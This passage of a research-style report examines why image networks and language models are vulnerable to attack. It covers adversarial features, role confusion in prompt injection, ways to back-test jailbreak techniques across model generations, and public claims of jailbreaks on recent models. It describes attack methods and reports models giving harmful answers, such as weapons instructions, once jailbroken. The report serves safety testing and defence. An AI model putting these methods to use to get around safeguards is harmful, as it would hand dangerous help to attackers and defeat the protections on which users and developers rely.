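The attacks were so small that, spread evenly over an image, they would change each pixel value by less than 0.5% of its range. The network trained on the robustified dataset had not been trained on attacked images, yet it classified 48% of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. The two networks differed only in their training data, so the data must be part of the reason that networks are vulnerable.

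In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with a clear picture of a dog marked "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

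If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have scored about 10% on real photographs, no better than guessing. It scored 63.3% when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when every photograph of one class, such as dogs, was given the same wrong label. The second version is the stricter test because the visible content of the images consistently matches the wrong answer, so only the invisible alterations could have taught the network the right one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

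The result also helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools another trained separately. Both have learned the same faint patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs, and those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by images designed to fool the original network.

### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can also come from accidents of training. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task from different random starting points. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them had the same effect on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of the usual kind.

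Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment. A new network trained on images with the usual alterations classified 23.7% of real photographs correctly. With the new alterations, the figure was only 2.5%, well below chance, because the network had learned the false labels. The new alterations contained almost no features that real members of the imitated class have.

A simpler case shows how such a bug can arise. Nakkiran made images that were all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. Overall brightness easily separates the two classes, and a small change cannot hide it. But when a network was trained until it matched almost all of the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny change to every pixel reversed its answer on nearly every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The weakness came from memorising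 the wrong labels, so removing it would not have taken away anything the network needed.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they come purely from the data. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough. Nakkiran accepts that both kinds of adversarial example exist, those from features and those from bugs, and thinks the attacker's search method determines which kind turns up. The two sides therefore disagree little about whether features or bugs are to blame, which makes it more important to know how common each is.

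Crawford and colleagues tested whether successful alterations to images changed features that networks generally use or were bugs in a single network. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting points and checked whether the alteration changed the copies' outputs too. If the copies responded as they would to a real image of another class, the alteration had changed a generally used feature. If their outputs hardly changed, it was a bug in the attacked network. The share of bugs fell as the attack grew stronger. When the attacker could change each pixel value by one step out of 255, up to 64.3% of the successful alterations were bugs. The share fell to 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight.

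These figures use the loosest of three cut-offs for what counts as a bug, and the strictest would lower the first figure to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues also expect no sharp boundary between bugs and features. Even so, bugs clearly matter most in the weakest attacks, and stronger attacks mainly use features.

Ordinary adversarial examples also withstand disturbance better than those made to be bugs. Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images of both kinds. About 95% of the ordinary examples still fooled the network as intended, while about 86% of those made to be bugs were classified correctly again.

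### How useful the features are

A feature can help with one task without being much use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks in four ways on datasets that contained only robust or only non-robust features. One was the usual training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network learned to match two versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or restore a noisy picture. Li and colleagues then tested how well a simple classifier could sort photographs using what each network had learned.

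Li and colleagues expressed each result as a fraction of what the same method achieved with ordinary photographs, and used the worst of the four as the score. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training rather than real features of the world.

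This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it. A network trained on labelled photographs still uses the shortcuts and is more accurate because of them, but it needs them only for that task and training method, not for vision in general. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, which is closer to filling in hidden patches than to sorting labelled photographs, so the finding is a reason not to assume that the theory applies to them.

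Li and colleagues also found that the robustified dataset gives little protection against stronger attacks, and inferred that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues found the same weakness but explain it differently. When the attacker could change each pixel value by eight steps, a network trained on robustified images scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for one with adversarial training. Fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks on the network trained on robustified images were bugs, so it seems to have relearned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them. If this explanation is right, cleaning the training data may not be enough to keep a feature out of the model.

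### Many features in a small space

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, offers a different explanation. Each feature is a direction in the space of the neurons' activity. Twenty neurons allow only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Features in these directions overlap slightly, but the overlap seldom causes problems because most features are absent from most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected superposition with adversarial examples, though the researchers were "hesitant to speculate" about how far it explains them in practice.

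An attacker can exploit the overlap. If feature i is active with strength a, it adds a × ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ to feature j, where ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ measures how much the two features' directions overlap. The network learns to filter out small amounts of this interference. But suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker activates all of them at a strength of 0.2. Each adds only 0.02 to the target, but together they add 1, which might match the target's strength when that feature is really present.

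Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks (adversarial training) also reduced superposition.

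Evidence from a full-sized image network is weaker because nobody can set the amount of superposition in one or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used a tool that tries to break a network's activity down into a few separate features. It worked better on networks that resist attack, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. They also found that the stronger of two attacks made the network's last layer activate 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images did, as expected if the attack works through interference. They accept that superposition may be only one of several causes.

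On this account, the features an attacker activates may be unrelated to the wrong answer. The network depends on the packing itself, which lets it do the work of a much larger network.

### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model, and jailbreaks differ from altered photographs in important ways. People can agree that an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog and that the change was small, but a jailbreak may rewrite a request completely. An image network is also trained from the start to label dogs, whereas a language model learns to refuse late in its training, from examples that the developer selects. The features that help it predict text may not be the ones that determine whether it refuses.

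The theory of non-robust features fits safeguard classifiers better. A classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text may rely on particular words. Those words predict harm, but a user can replace them, so they are useful non-robust features. This could explain why simple encodings helped known jailbreaks get past Llama Guard, although that result alone does not establish the cause.

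*Jailbroken* (2023), an influential early paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, proposed two reasons why models' refusal training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that a model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and some prompts bring these aims into conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns to handle far more kinds of text than its refusal training covers, so it may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. On either explanation, what makes a jailbreak possible would already be in the model before release. But both explain how models behave, and they date from a time when models and refusal training were much less developed.

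Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal workings of language models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, in which special markers separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and material from tools such as web pages. These sources carry different authority. For example, a model should follow its user's instructions but not instructions it finds on a web page. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a passage's source largely by how it sounds, and they call the resulting mistake role confusion.

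Researchers tested attacks in which outside text resembled a source the model trusts. When they reworded the same arguments in a different style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so most of the effect must have come from the style.

Ye and colleagues placed the same passages of ordinary web text after each of the markers, then trained a simple detector to tell from a model's internal activity which marker it had seen. Since the passages were identical, the detector could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied it to user messages marked as tool output, the detector still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, across four models. They could measure this confusion about the text's source before the model wrote anything. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, the attempts that caused the least confusion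 succeeded 2% of the time, and those that caused the most succeeded 70% of the time.

This is good evidence that a specific weakness inside language models contributes to some attacks. It covers only attacks in which the model mistakes text for something with more authority, which excludes many jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues applied the detector only to models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they leave open whether other types of attack work the same way.

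Role confusion partly fits the idea that jailbreaks exploit features the model needs. An assistant would be much less useful if it didn't act on its user's instructions or, when it reasons before answering, rely on its own conclusions. The attack exploits this reliance through the model's use of style to identify the source of a passage, which the model may not need because the markers already identify the source.

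### The cost of removing a route

The accounts make different predictions about what a developer would give up by removing the routes.

| Account | Tested on | Likely cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful non-robust features | Image networks | Some accuracy |
| Bugs | Image networks | Little or none |
| Superposition | Toy networks and, indirectly, one image network | Capacity, or a larger network |
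| Competing objectives | Language models | Some willingness to follow instructions |
| Mismatched generalisation | Language models | Little for each gap, but there may be very many gaps |
| Role confusion | Language models | Depends on the defence |

The figures for image networks broadly agree with the first two rows. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.25% to 90.83%. Removing bugs seems to reduce accuracy less. Crawford and colleagues tested a training method that favours solutions in which small changes to the weights do little harm. With three steps of change allowed per pixel value, it cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 39.6% to 16.2%, and an earlier study they cite found that it did not reduce ordinary accuracy. But removing bugs gave little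 protection against any but the weakest attacks. The method left the non-robust features as easy to manipulate as before, and accuracy under the same attack rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Even the loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task on which a network could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training always finds an accurate solution that is not robust. Gorton and Lewis, however, write that the trade-off is fundamental and unavoidable if superposition is the main cause, because a network without superposition would lose the extra capacity it provides. A developer might be able to restore that capacity with a larger network, which would require more computing rather than a loss of ability.

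Fixing role confusion may make a model less useful, depending on how the developer does it. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise known attacks. A model that learns to distrust text resembling an attack must also distrust genuine text that resembles one, including its own reasoning. If it treats every request to upload a file as suspicious, it will sometimes refuse a user who wants the file uploaded. A model that reliably tracked where each passage came from would not have this problem, but Ye and colleagues leave open how to train one.

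Sometimes the model needs the dangerous capability itself. A coding assistant does the same work to find faults in a program whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, so no improvement in robustness would separate the two uses. This overlap matters in the Claude Fable 5 case of June 2026. A classifier could block some requests to find faults, but it would also block some legitimate ones by mistake.

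The accounts also differ on whether a jailbreak should still work after the model is retrained. Bugs are specific to one training run, so retraining should remove most old bugs and introduce new ones. Useful features come from the data and the task, so a model retrained on similar data is likely to learn them again. If this holds for language models, a jailbreak that works on several independently trained models probably relies on something they all learned, while one that works on only one version may have first appeared with that version.

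## How to check whether a technique is older than the safeguard it defeats

Testers can check whether a jailbreak still works from one model to the next if they have kept the older model or a dated record of the technique. They can run old techniques on a new system, or new techniques on old systems, to learn when a way around the safeguards first existed. Biologists did a similar back-test in 1978, when they compared soil bacteria from thirty-year-old collections with newly collected bacteria.

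A complete back-test has four steps:

1. Date each technique from public records.
2. On release day, run an archive of older techniques on the new system.
3. When people report new techniques after the release, run them on the system's predecessors.
4. Repeat the runs with the safeguard switched off.

### Dating a technique

The two best-known public archives of jailbreaks date from 2023. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Xinyue Shen and colleagues assembled JailbreakHub from prompts that people posted on Reddit, Discord and similar sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Both archives are now mainly of historical use, because the chatbots these jailbreaks were meant for are long out of date.

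Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a timeline from JailbreakChat and JailbreakHub. They recovered 188 old snapshots of JailbreakChat from the Internet Archive and found 76 distinct jailbreaks that fitted their criteria. JailbreakHub had 2,674 prompts after they removed duplicates, but only about 900 were universal jailbreaks. The rest included role-plays that served a single purpose, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, and harmless text. A tester who ran all of JailbreakHub would get a low success rate partly because most of the prompts were never general techniques.

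A back-test should date each JailbreakChat prompt by the first snapshot that contains it. Piet and colleagues treated a prompt as new on the day its votes peaked, because they wanted to simulate when ordinary users would start to use it. In a back-test, that rule would date techniques too late and make some known ones look new.

### Running the tests

Testers should send each archived prompt, unchanged, to the complete system several times, because a model's answers vary. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers to every prompt and scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). They called the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. If one answer scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.1 but the success is 1, and success is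 the measure that matters when an attacker can keep trying.

Testers should try techniques found after release on an unchanged copy of the release-day system as well as its predecessor, because the developer may have changed the product since then.

Switching off a classifier is simple, but removing refusal training requires a copy of the model from before that training, which outsiders seldom have. Switching the safeguard off dates the capability and also shows which layer the technique defeated.

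The tester should also send the plain harmful request to the complete system, with no jailbreak. If the system answers it, the technique wasn't needed and its age is irrelevant. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) sent 400 plain requests to four generations of Google's Gemma models, and between 4.6% and 11.3% drew a harmful answer.

| Result | What it implies |
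|---|---|
| An archived prompt works on release day | The system shipped with a route, and a known technique worked without adaptation |
| An archived prompt fails | That wording is not a route, but the idea behind it may still work |
| A later technique works on the release-day copy | The system shipped with a route, whether or not anyone knew the technique |
| A later technique also works on the predecessor | The weakness is probably older than the new release |
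| A later technique fails on the predecessor | The weakness may be new, or the older model may be unable to follow the prompt |
| The model does the harmful task before refusal training | The capability is older than the safeguard |

A model can resist a jailbreak because it is not capable enough to follow the jailbreak's instructions. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models sometimes gave fewer harmful answers than larger ones because they lost track of complicated instructions and gave incoherent or off-topic answers.

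### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot (the numbers in this example are invented). Testers have an archive of 200 techniques from before the release, and 12 of them work on release day. Over the following months, people report 10 more techniques. All 10 work on a saved copy of the release-day system, and 7 also defeat the previous model, but only 3 had appeared in public before the release.

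The 12 successes show that the system was released with ways around its safeguards and that known techniques worked on it without adaptation. The 6% success rate is less informative because it depends on which prompts are in the archive. Adding another 200 obsolete prompts would have halved the rate without removing any way around the safeguards.

All 10 later techniques use ways around the safeguards that already existed when the system shipped. Only 3 of the techniques were public by then, so at least 4 of the 7 that defeat the previous model were still unpublished. These 4 are the closest match to the penicillin-destroying enzyme in *E. coli*, because the weakness existed before any public record of it. Some attackers may have known about them privately.

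The 3 techniques that had already been public should make the testers suspicious of their archive. Either the archive lacked them, or it contained versions whose wording failed on release day, and someone has since adapted them.

Another 3 of the 10 techniques fail on the previous model. If that model can't do the harmful task even without its safeguards, we can't tell from these failures whether the weakness is new. If it can do the task without them, the new release may have introduced the weakness.

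Ten techniques are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, 7 out of 10 would be compatible with a true share from about 35% to 93%. They are not random, because attackers often start from whatever worked on the last model, so reported techniques probably overstate how many weaknesses carry over.

### When the wording fails but the idea survives

Developers train their models on public jailbreaks, so an archived prompt may fail only because the model has seen it or something very like it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used public training data that included jailbreaks collected online. Some of these prompts also appeared in standard tests, so the researchers removed the overlapping prompts before testing their models.

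*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows a very large difference between a wording and an idea. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack, and later added Fable 5.1. One family applies fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-plays. In the other three, an AI attacker rewrites the request. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful.

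| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Search through many rewrites | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Researchers had published the methods for repeated rewriting and for search by 2024, long before any of these models, but every prompt the methods produce is new. A back-test could therefore give two different results, both correct, depending on whether a technique is defined as a fixed text or as a method. Almost no old texts work on these models, while old methods still get harmful answers to between 5% and 9% of requests.

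A single persuasive rewrite hardly ever worked on Fable 5 but worked on 7.63% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1, so a developer can't assume that a good result for one version will hold for the next. If that comparison is sound, many of the routes around Fable 5.1's safeguards were new, although the technique was old. But the attacker model also changed between the two rounds, and Franco considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size.

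Refusals can also hide a remaining weakness. Fable 5 returned an empty answer to 44% of the attempts in the two attack families used against all three models. Among attempts that got a non-empty answer, search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%).

### Answers that only look harmful

Testers usually rely on an AI grader to judge thousands of answers, and many graders count too many of them as harmful. Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, had not plainly refused a jailbreak attempt. Human reviewers judged that only 73 of them, about 22%, fully answered the harmful question. The grader from one widely used benchmark identified nearly all of these, but only 23.6% of the answers it marked as successes were real successes. Another grader made the opposite error, missing about three quarters of the real successes.

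If the testers in the invented example had used a grader that was right about only 23.6% of the answers it marked as successes, about 3 of their 12 seemingly working techniques would actually work. But they could not rely on this correction, because a grader's precision changes with the mix of answers it grades.

Overcounting is a particular problem for back-tests, because old prompts often get an answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful. Counting these answers as successes can make a technique that no longer works appear effective. Mitra first counted every non-refusal as a success, then revised the study to require harmful content as well. The original method had overstated success by a factor of two to three when attacks ran on the model they were designed for, and by a factor of six to sixteen when they ran on other generations.

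Checking a sample by hand helps. Chang and colleagues' grader put their models' average rate of failing to refuse at 52.8%, but a human audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. The checker has to read whole answers, because Franco found that around a fifth of confirmed jailbreaks began like a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

### Old techniques on new models

Software companies use regression testing, rerunning old tests after every change to make sure that fixed faults do not return. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company tested its GPT-6 Astra model to make sure that all the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods "remain covered". It also searched for new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, on release day, describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

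A regression test is the second step of a back-test, run with a private archive that may include techniques that never became public. But the developer can fix any failures before release, so a pass shows only that those jailbreaks no longer work on the finished system. The number that worked at first would be more useful for judging how much carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI's two statements include neither that number nor the size of the archive.

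In a separate set of tests, OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement if the test was fair to both models. The comparison would unfairly favor Astra if many of the prompts came from attacks on Sol, or if Astra had trained on similar prompts. The figures also count refusals rather than harmful answers, and OpenAI presents them as a measure of the model, which is only one layer of the product.

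Independent studies disagree about whether old techniques weaken with each generation of models. Huang and colleagues applied 11 published methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting 660 prompts on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) found the opposite in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They ran the same 726 prompts on two generations of two leading model families and had people rate the answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

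The disagreement may arise because professional red-teamers wrote the 726 prompts for the study, whereas developers could already read about the 11 published methods and train against them. If so, testing new models with archives of famous jailbreaks makes the models look safer than they are.

The answer also depends on how much a jailbreak has to unlock. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found none on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the most recent Claude and GPT models, whether they combined known methods at random or with expert guidance. This is compatible with Franco's 8.5% for Opus 4.8, because a method can succeed on many scattered requests without being reliable in any one area.

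### New techniques on old safeguards

Piet and colleagues in effect ran the third step of a back-test on a classifier. They trained it to recognise jailbreaks from the first month of their 2023 timeline, then tested it, unchanged, on jailbreaks from the next nine months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The classifier never changed, so the ways around it existed from the start, even though people wrote or popularised the prompts only later. It still caught about 94% of the later jailbreaks, so most new prompts resembled old ones closely enough for it to recognise. The test covered only the classifier, so some of the prompts it missed might have failed against the model behind it. The people who wrote the prompts were not trying to evade this classifier, and attackers who were trying to would probably have succeeded more often.

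When trained only on the first month's data and set to block just 0.1% of harmless requests, the classifier missed about 4% of jailbreaks. Retraining it each week on its own judgements cut that to 0.3%. Piet and colleagues warn that retraining this way works only while jailbreaks change slowly.

Mitra tested whole models, using an automated search to develop attacks against each of the four Gemma generations. The search repeatedly altered prompts and kept the best of each type. Mitra then ran each generation's attacks on the other three. The attacks got harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the model they were developed against, and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on other generations. Attacks developed against newer models did not work much better on older models than attacks developed against older models did on newer ones.

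These rates are no higher than we would expect from the plain requests. On Gemma 4, for example, attacks from earlier generations succeeded 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, while the 400 plain requests succeeded 4.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the mix of requests differed, but it gives no sign that the disguises themselves still helped. When Mitra bred new attacks on Gemma 4 with the same method, 12.3% succeeded, so the method still worked after three changes of generation even though nearly all of the individual prompts had stopped working.

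### Why some jailbreaks carry over and others do not

Mitra's result seems to conflict with the common experience that a jailbreak for one model works on another. Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They found that whether a jailbreak transfers depends on how strong it is on the first model and how alike the two models are.

To measure likeness, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly in its internal activity. If G and G′ are the sets of all such links in two models, then

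similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of links they share divided by the number found in either. Each model has a million links, so two models that share 400,000 have a similarity of 400,000 / 1,600,000, or 0.25.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, with no exceptions among very similar pairs. When Angell and colleagues trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests, the models became more alike and jailbreaks carried over more often, which suggests that similarity is part of the cause. Because harmless prompts do not trigger refusals, the result also suggests that jailbreaks exploit how a model represents text in general. That would support the claim that the feature a jailbreak exploits is older than the safeguard.

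Chang and colleagues tested more directly when a weakness arises. They started with small models from 75 runs of pretraining (the long stage before refusal training), three on each of 25 collections of text. They then gave two copies of each model the same later training, but with the examples in a different order. Finally, they ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 finished models and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

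| What two models share | Correlation between their results | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same text, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

("Reliable" means that the prompt avoided a refusal at least nine times in ten.)

Repeating the refusal training hardly changed which jailbreaks worked, but repeating the pretraining changed it considerably. Much of the weakness therefore seems to depend on something already in the model before refusal training. Refusal training may still make a difference, since every model in the main experiment learned from the same safety examples. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Chang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the internal structure behind refusals exists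 before refusal training.

The experiment also bears on whether jailbreaks exploit useful features or accidents of training. If jailbreaks relied only on patterns in the data, two training runs on the same text should have produced nearly the same weaknesses. But those weaknesses were only slightly more alike than the ones from two runs on different texts. Any two models still had much in common, partly because all the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and give way to the strongest jailbreaks. The differences between models' weaknesses came mostly from the particular run.

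A tester who runs a new technique on a predecessor should find out whether the two models share a pretraining run, as they may if the developer has only updated the later training. If they do, the technique will probably work on both, even if it exploits a chance feature of that run. The test is independent only if the developer pretrained the two models separately from scratch.

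## What the time from release to first jailbreak shows

A back-test needs a saved copy of the older model, which few outsiders have. The public more often hears about a model's release lag, the time from its release to the first reported jailbreak. A lag of only a few hours suggests that a way around the safeguards existed at release. Many people also conclude that attackers already knew the technique, but a short lag doesn't show that.

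### Public claims from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after internal and external testers had spent about 5,000 hours trying to make it fail. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The article says the groups obtained detailed instructions for explosive devices, but it describes such instructions for only two of them, both times for a Molotov cocktail. For the third group, SPLX, it gives mainly test scores.

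The claim about Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), by AIM Intelligence, which sells automated red-teaming and guardrails. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier states in one line that someone bypassed Claude Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks. He does not identify who claimed the bypass or describe any output, though readers' comments credit a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator.

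FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, measured the cost of jailbreaking a model instead of the time it took. It tested four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that research on four leading models, apparently the same tests, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them.

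In *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*, Aliyeva reports a claim by Mindgard, a British security-testing company, about two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

| Model | Claimant | Claimed time | What the claimant obtained | Universal? | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | NeuralTrust | Within a day of release | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | Not shown | None reported |
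| GPT-5 | Tenable | Within a day of release | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | Not shown | None reported |
| GPT-5 | SPLX | Within a day of release | Low scores on more than 1,000 attack scenarios | Not shown | None reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIM Intelligence | Under five minutes, starting point not given | A satirical presentation about the model's own failure | Not stated | None reported |
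| Claude Opus 4.6 | AIM Intelligence | 30 minutes | Instructions for biological and chemical weapons | "Near-universal", according to the claimant | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | Pliny the Liberator, according to readers' comments | Within days of release | A bypass of the cyber safeguards, output not described | Not stated | None reported |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | Not given | Help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Apparently yes | None reported |
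| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | Mindgard | Not given | Instructions related to biological weapons and contract killings | Not shown | None reported, though Moonshot AI opened an internal review |

Two companies separately reported the same kind of result for GPT-5, so the model probably did give such instructions that day. Each of the other claims has only one source. Schneier's post repeats a claim without testing it, so it adds no evidence. FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5 is the most useful for comparing models, because FAR.AI ran the same test on all four, but it doesn't include how long after release the jailbreak came.

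### When the clock starts and stops

AIM Intelligence writes that it bypassed Opus 4.6 "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6". This could mean the jailbreak came half an hour after release, or that it took half an hour of work done later. The company announced the result on 11 February, so in the second case the jailbreak could have come up to five days after release.

The release date can be unclear too. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026), OpenAI launched the model on 3 September 2026 but planned to bring it to paying users and outside software developers over the following week. A jailbreak on 8 September might then have come five days after some customers got access and on the same day that others did. OpenAI had also paused Astra about a month before the launch because it triggered safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra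 model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). So some people had access to a version of the model well before its release.

Outsiders sometimes have early access as well. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and Davies says his team at the UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI on GPT-5. If a tester spends three weeks before release finding a jailbreak and announces it on release day, the lag from release to jailbreak is zero. SC Media does not say whether any of the three groups had access to GPT-5 before 7 August.

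Publication may also come long after discovery. Mindgard says it found its jailbreaks in July and e-mailed Moonshot AI on the 27th, then again about a week later. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (then called xAI), the maker of Grok, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the episode in August 2026, so dating the jailbreak by their article would place it ten months too late.

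### Trivial and grave results

GPT-5's safeguards failed when it gave instructions for making a petrol bomb. Those instructions give an attacker very little, because people have made petrol bombs for generations without a chatbot. Working instructions for spreading smallpox would help an attacker far more, yet headlines use the word "jailbreak" for both.

Developers have begun to grade the difference, at least for computer security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a first version of its rating framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (2026) explains that it scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures:

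- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do anyway
- how wide a range of tasks it unlocks
- how easily someone can put it to use
- how easily someone can find it

The added capability matters most. A jailbreak that helps attackers flood a website with traffic scores zero for added capability if they can already buy an equally good service elsewhere.

The score also depends on the date. In its draft scale from July 2026, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If the model had found the flaw before anyone else could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would rate zero.

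Neither scale covers weapons outside computing, but the same reasoning applies to the claims about GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The Molotov instructions would add almost nothing to what people can already find. The instructions AIM Intelligence describes could add a great deal, but only if they are accurate and complete, and outsiders can't check that from the press release. Publishing the answers would itself be dangerous, so the claims that matter most are often the hardest for the public to verify.

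Severity also depends on the product around the model. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks an incident should be judged by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. Configuration can matter even without any such consequences. In SPLX's safety tests, GPT-5 scored 13.6% with no standing safety instructions and 57.1% with a basic set. A claim that leaves out the configuration may describe a system that few customers use.

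### Attempts and discoveries that nobody reports

SC Media's article reports that three groups jailbroke GPT-5, but not how many others tried that day and failed. People seldom publish failures. Three successes among four groups would suggest a much weaker system than three among 4,000, but the headline would be the same either way.

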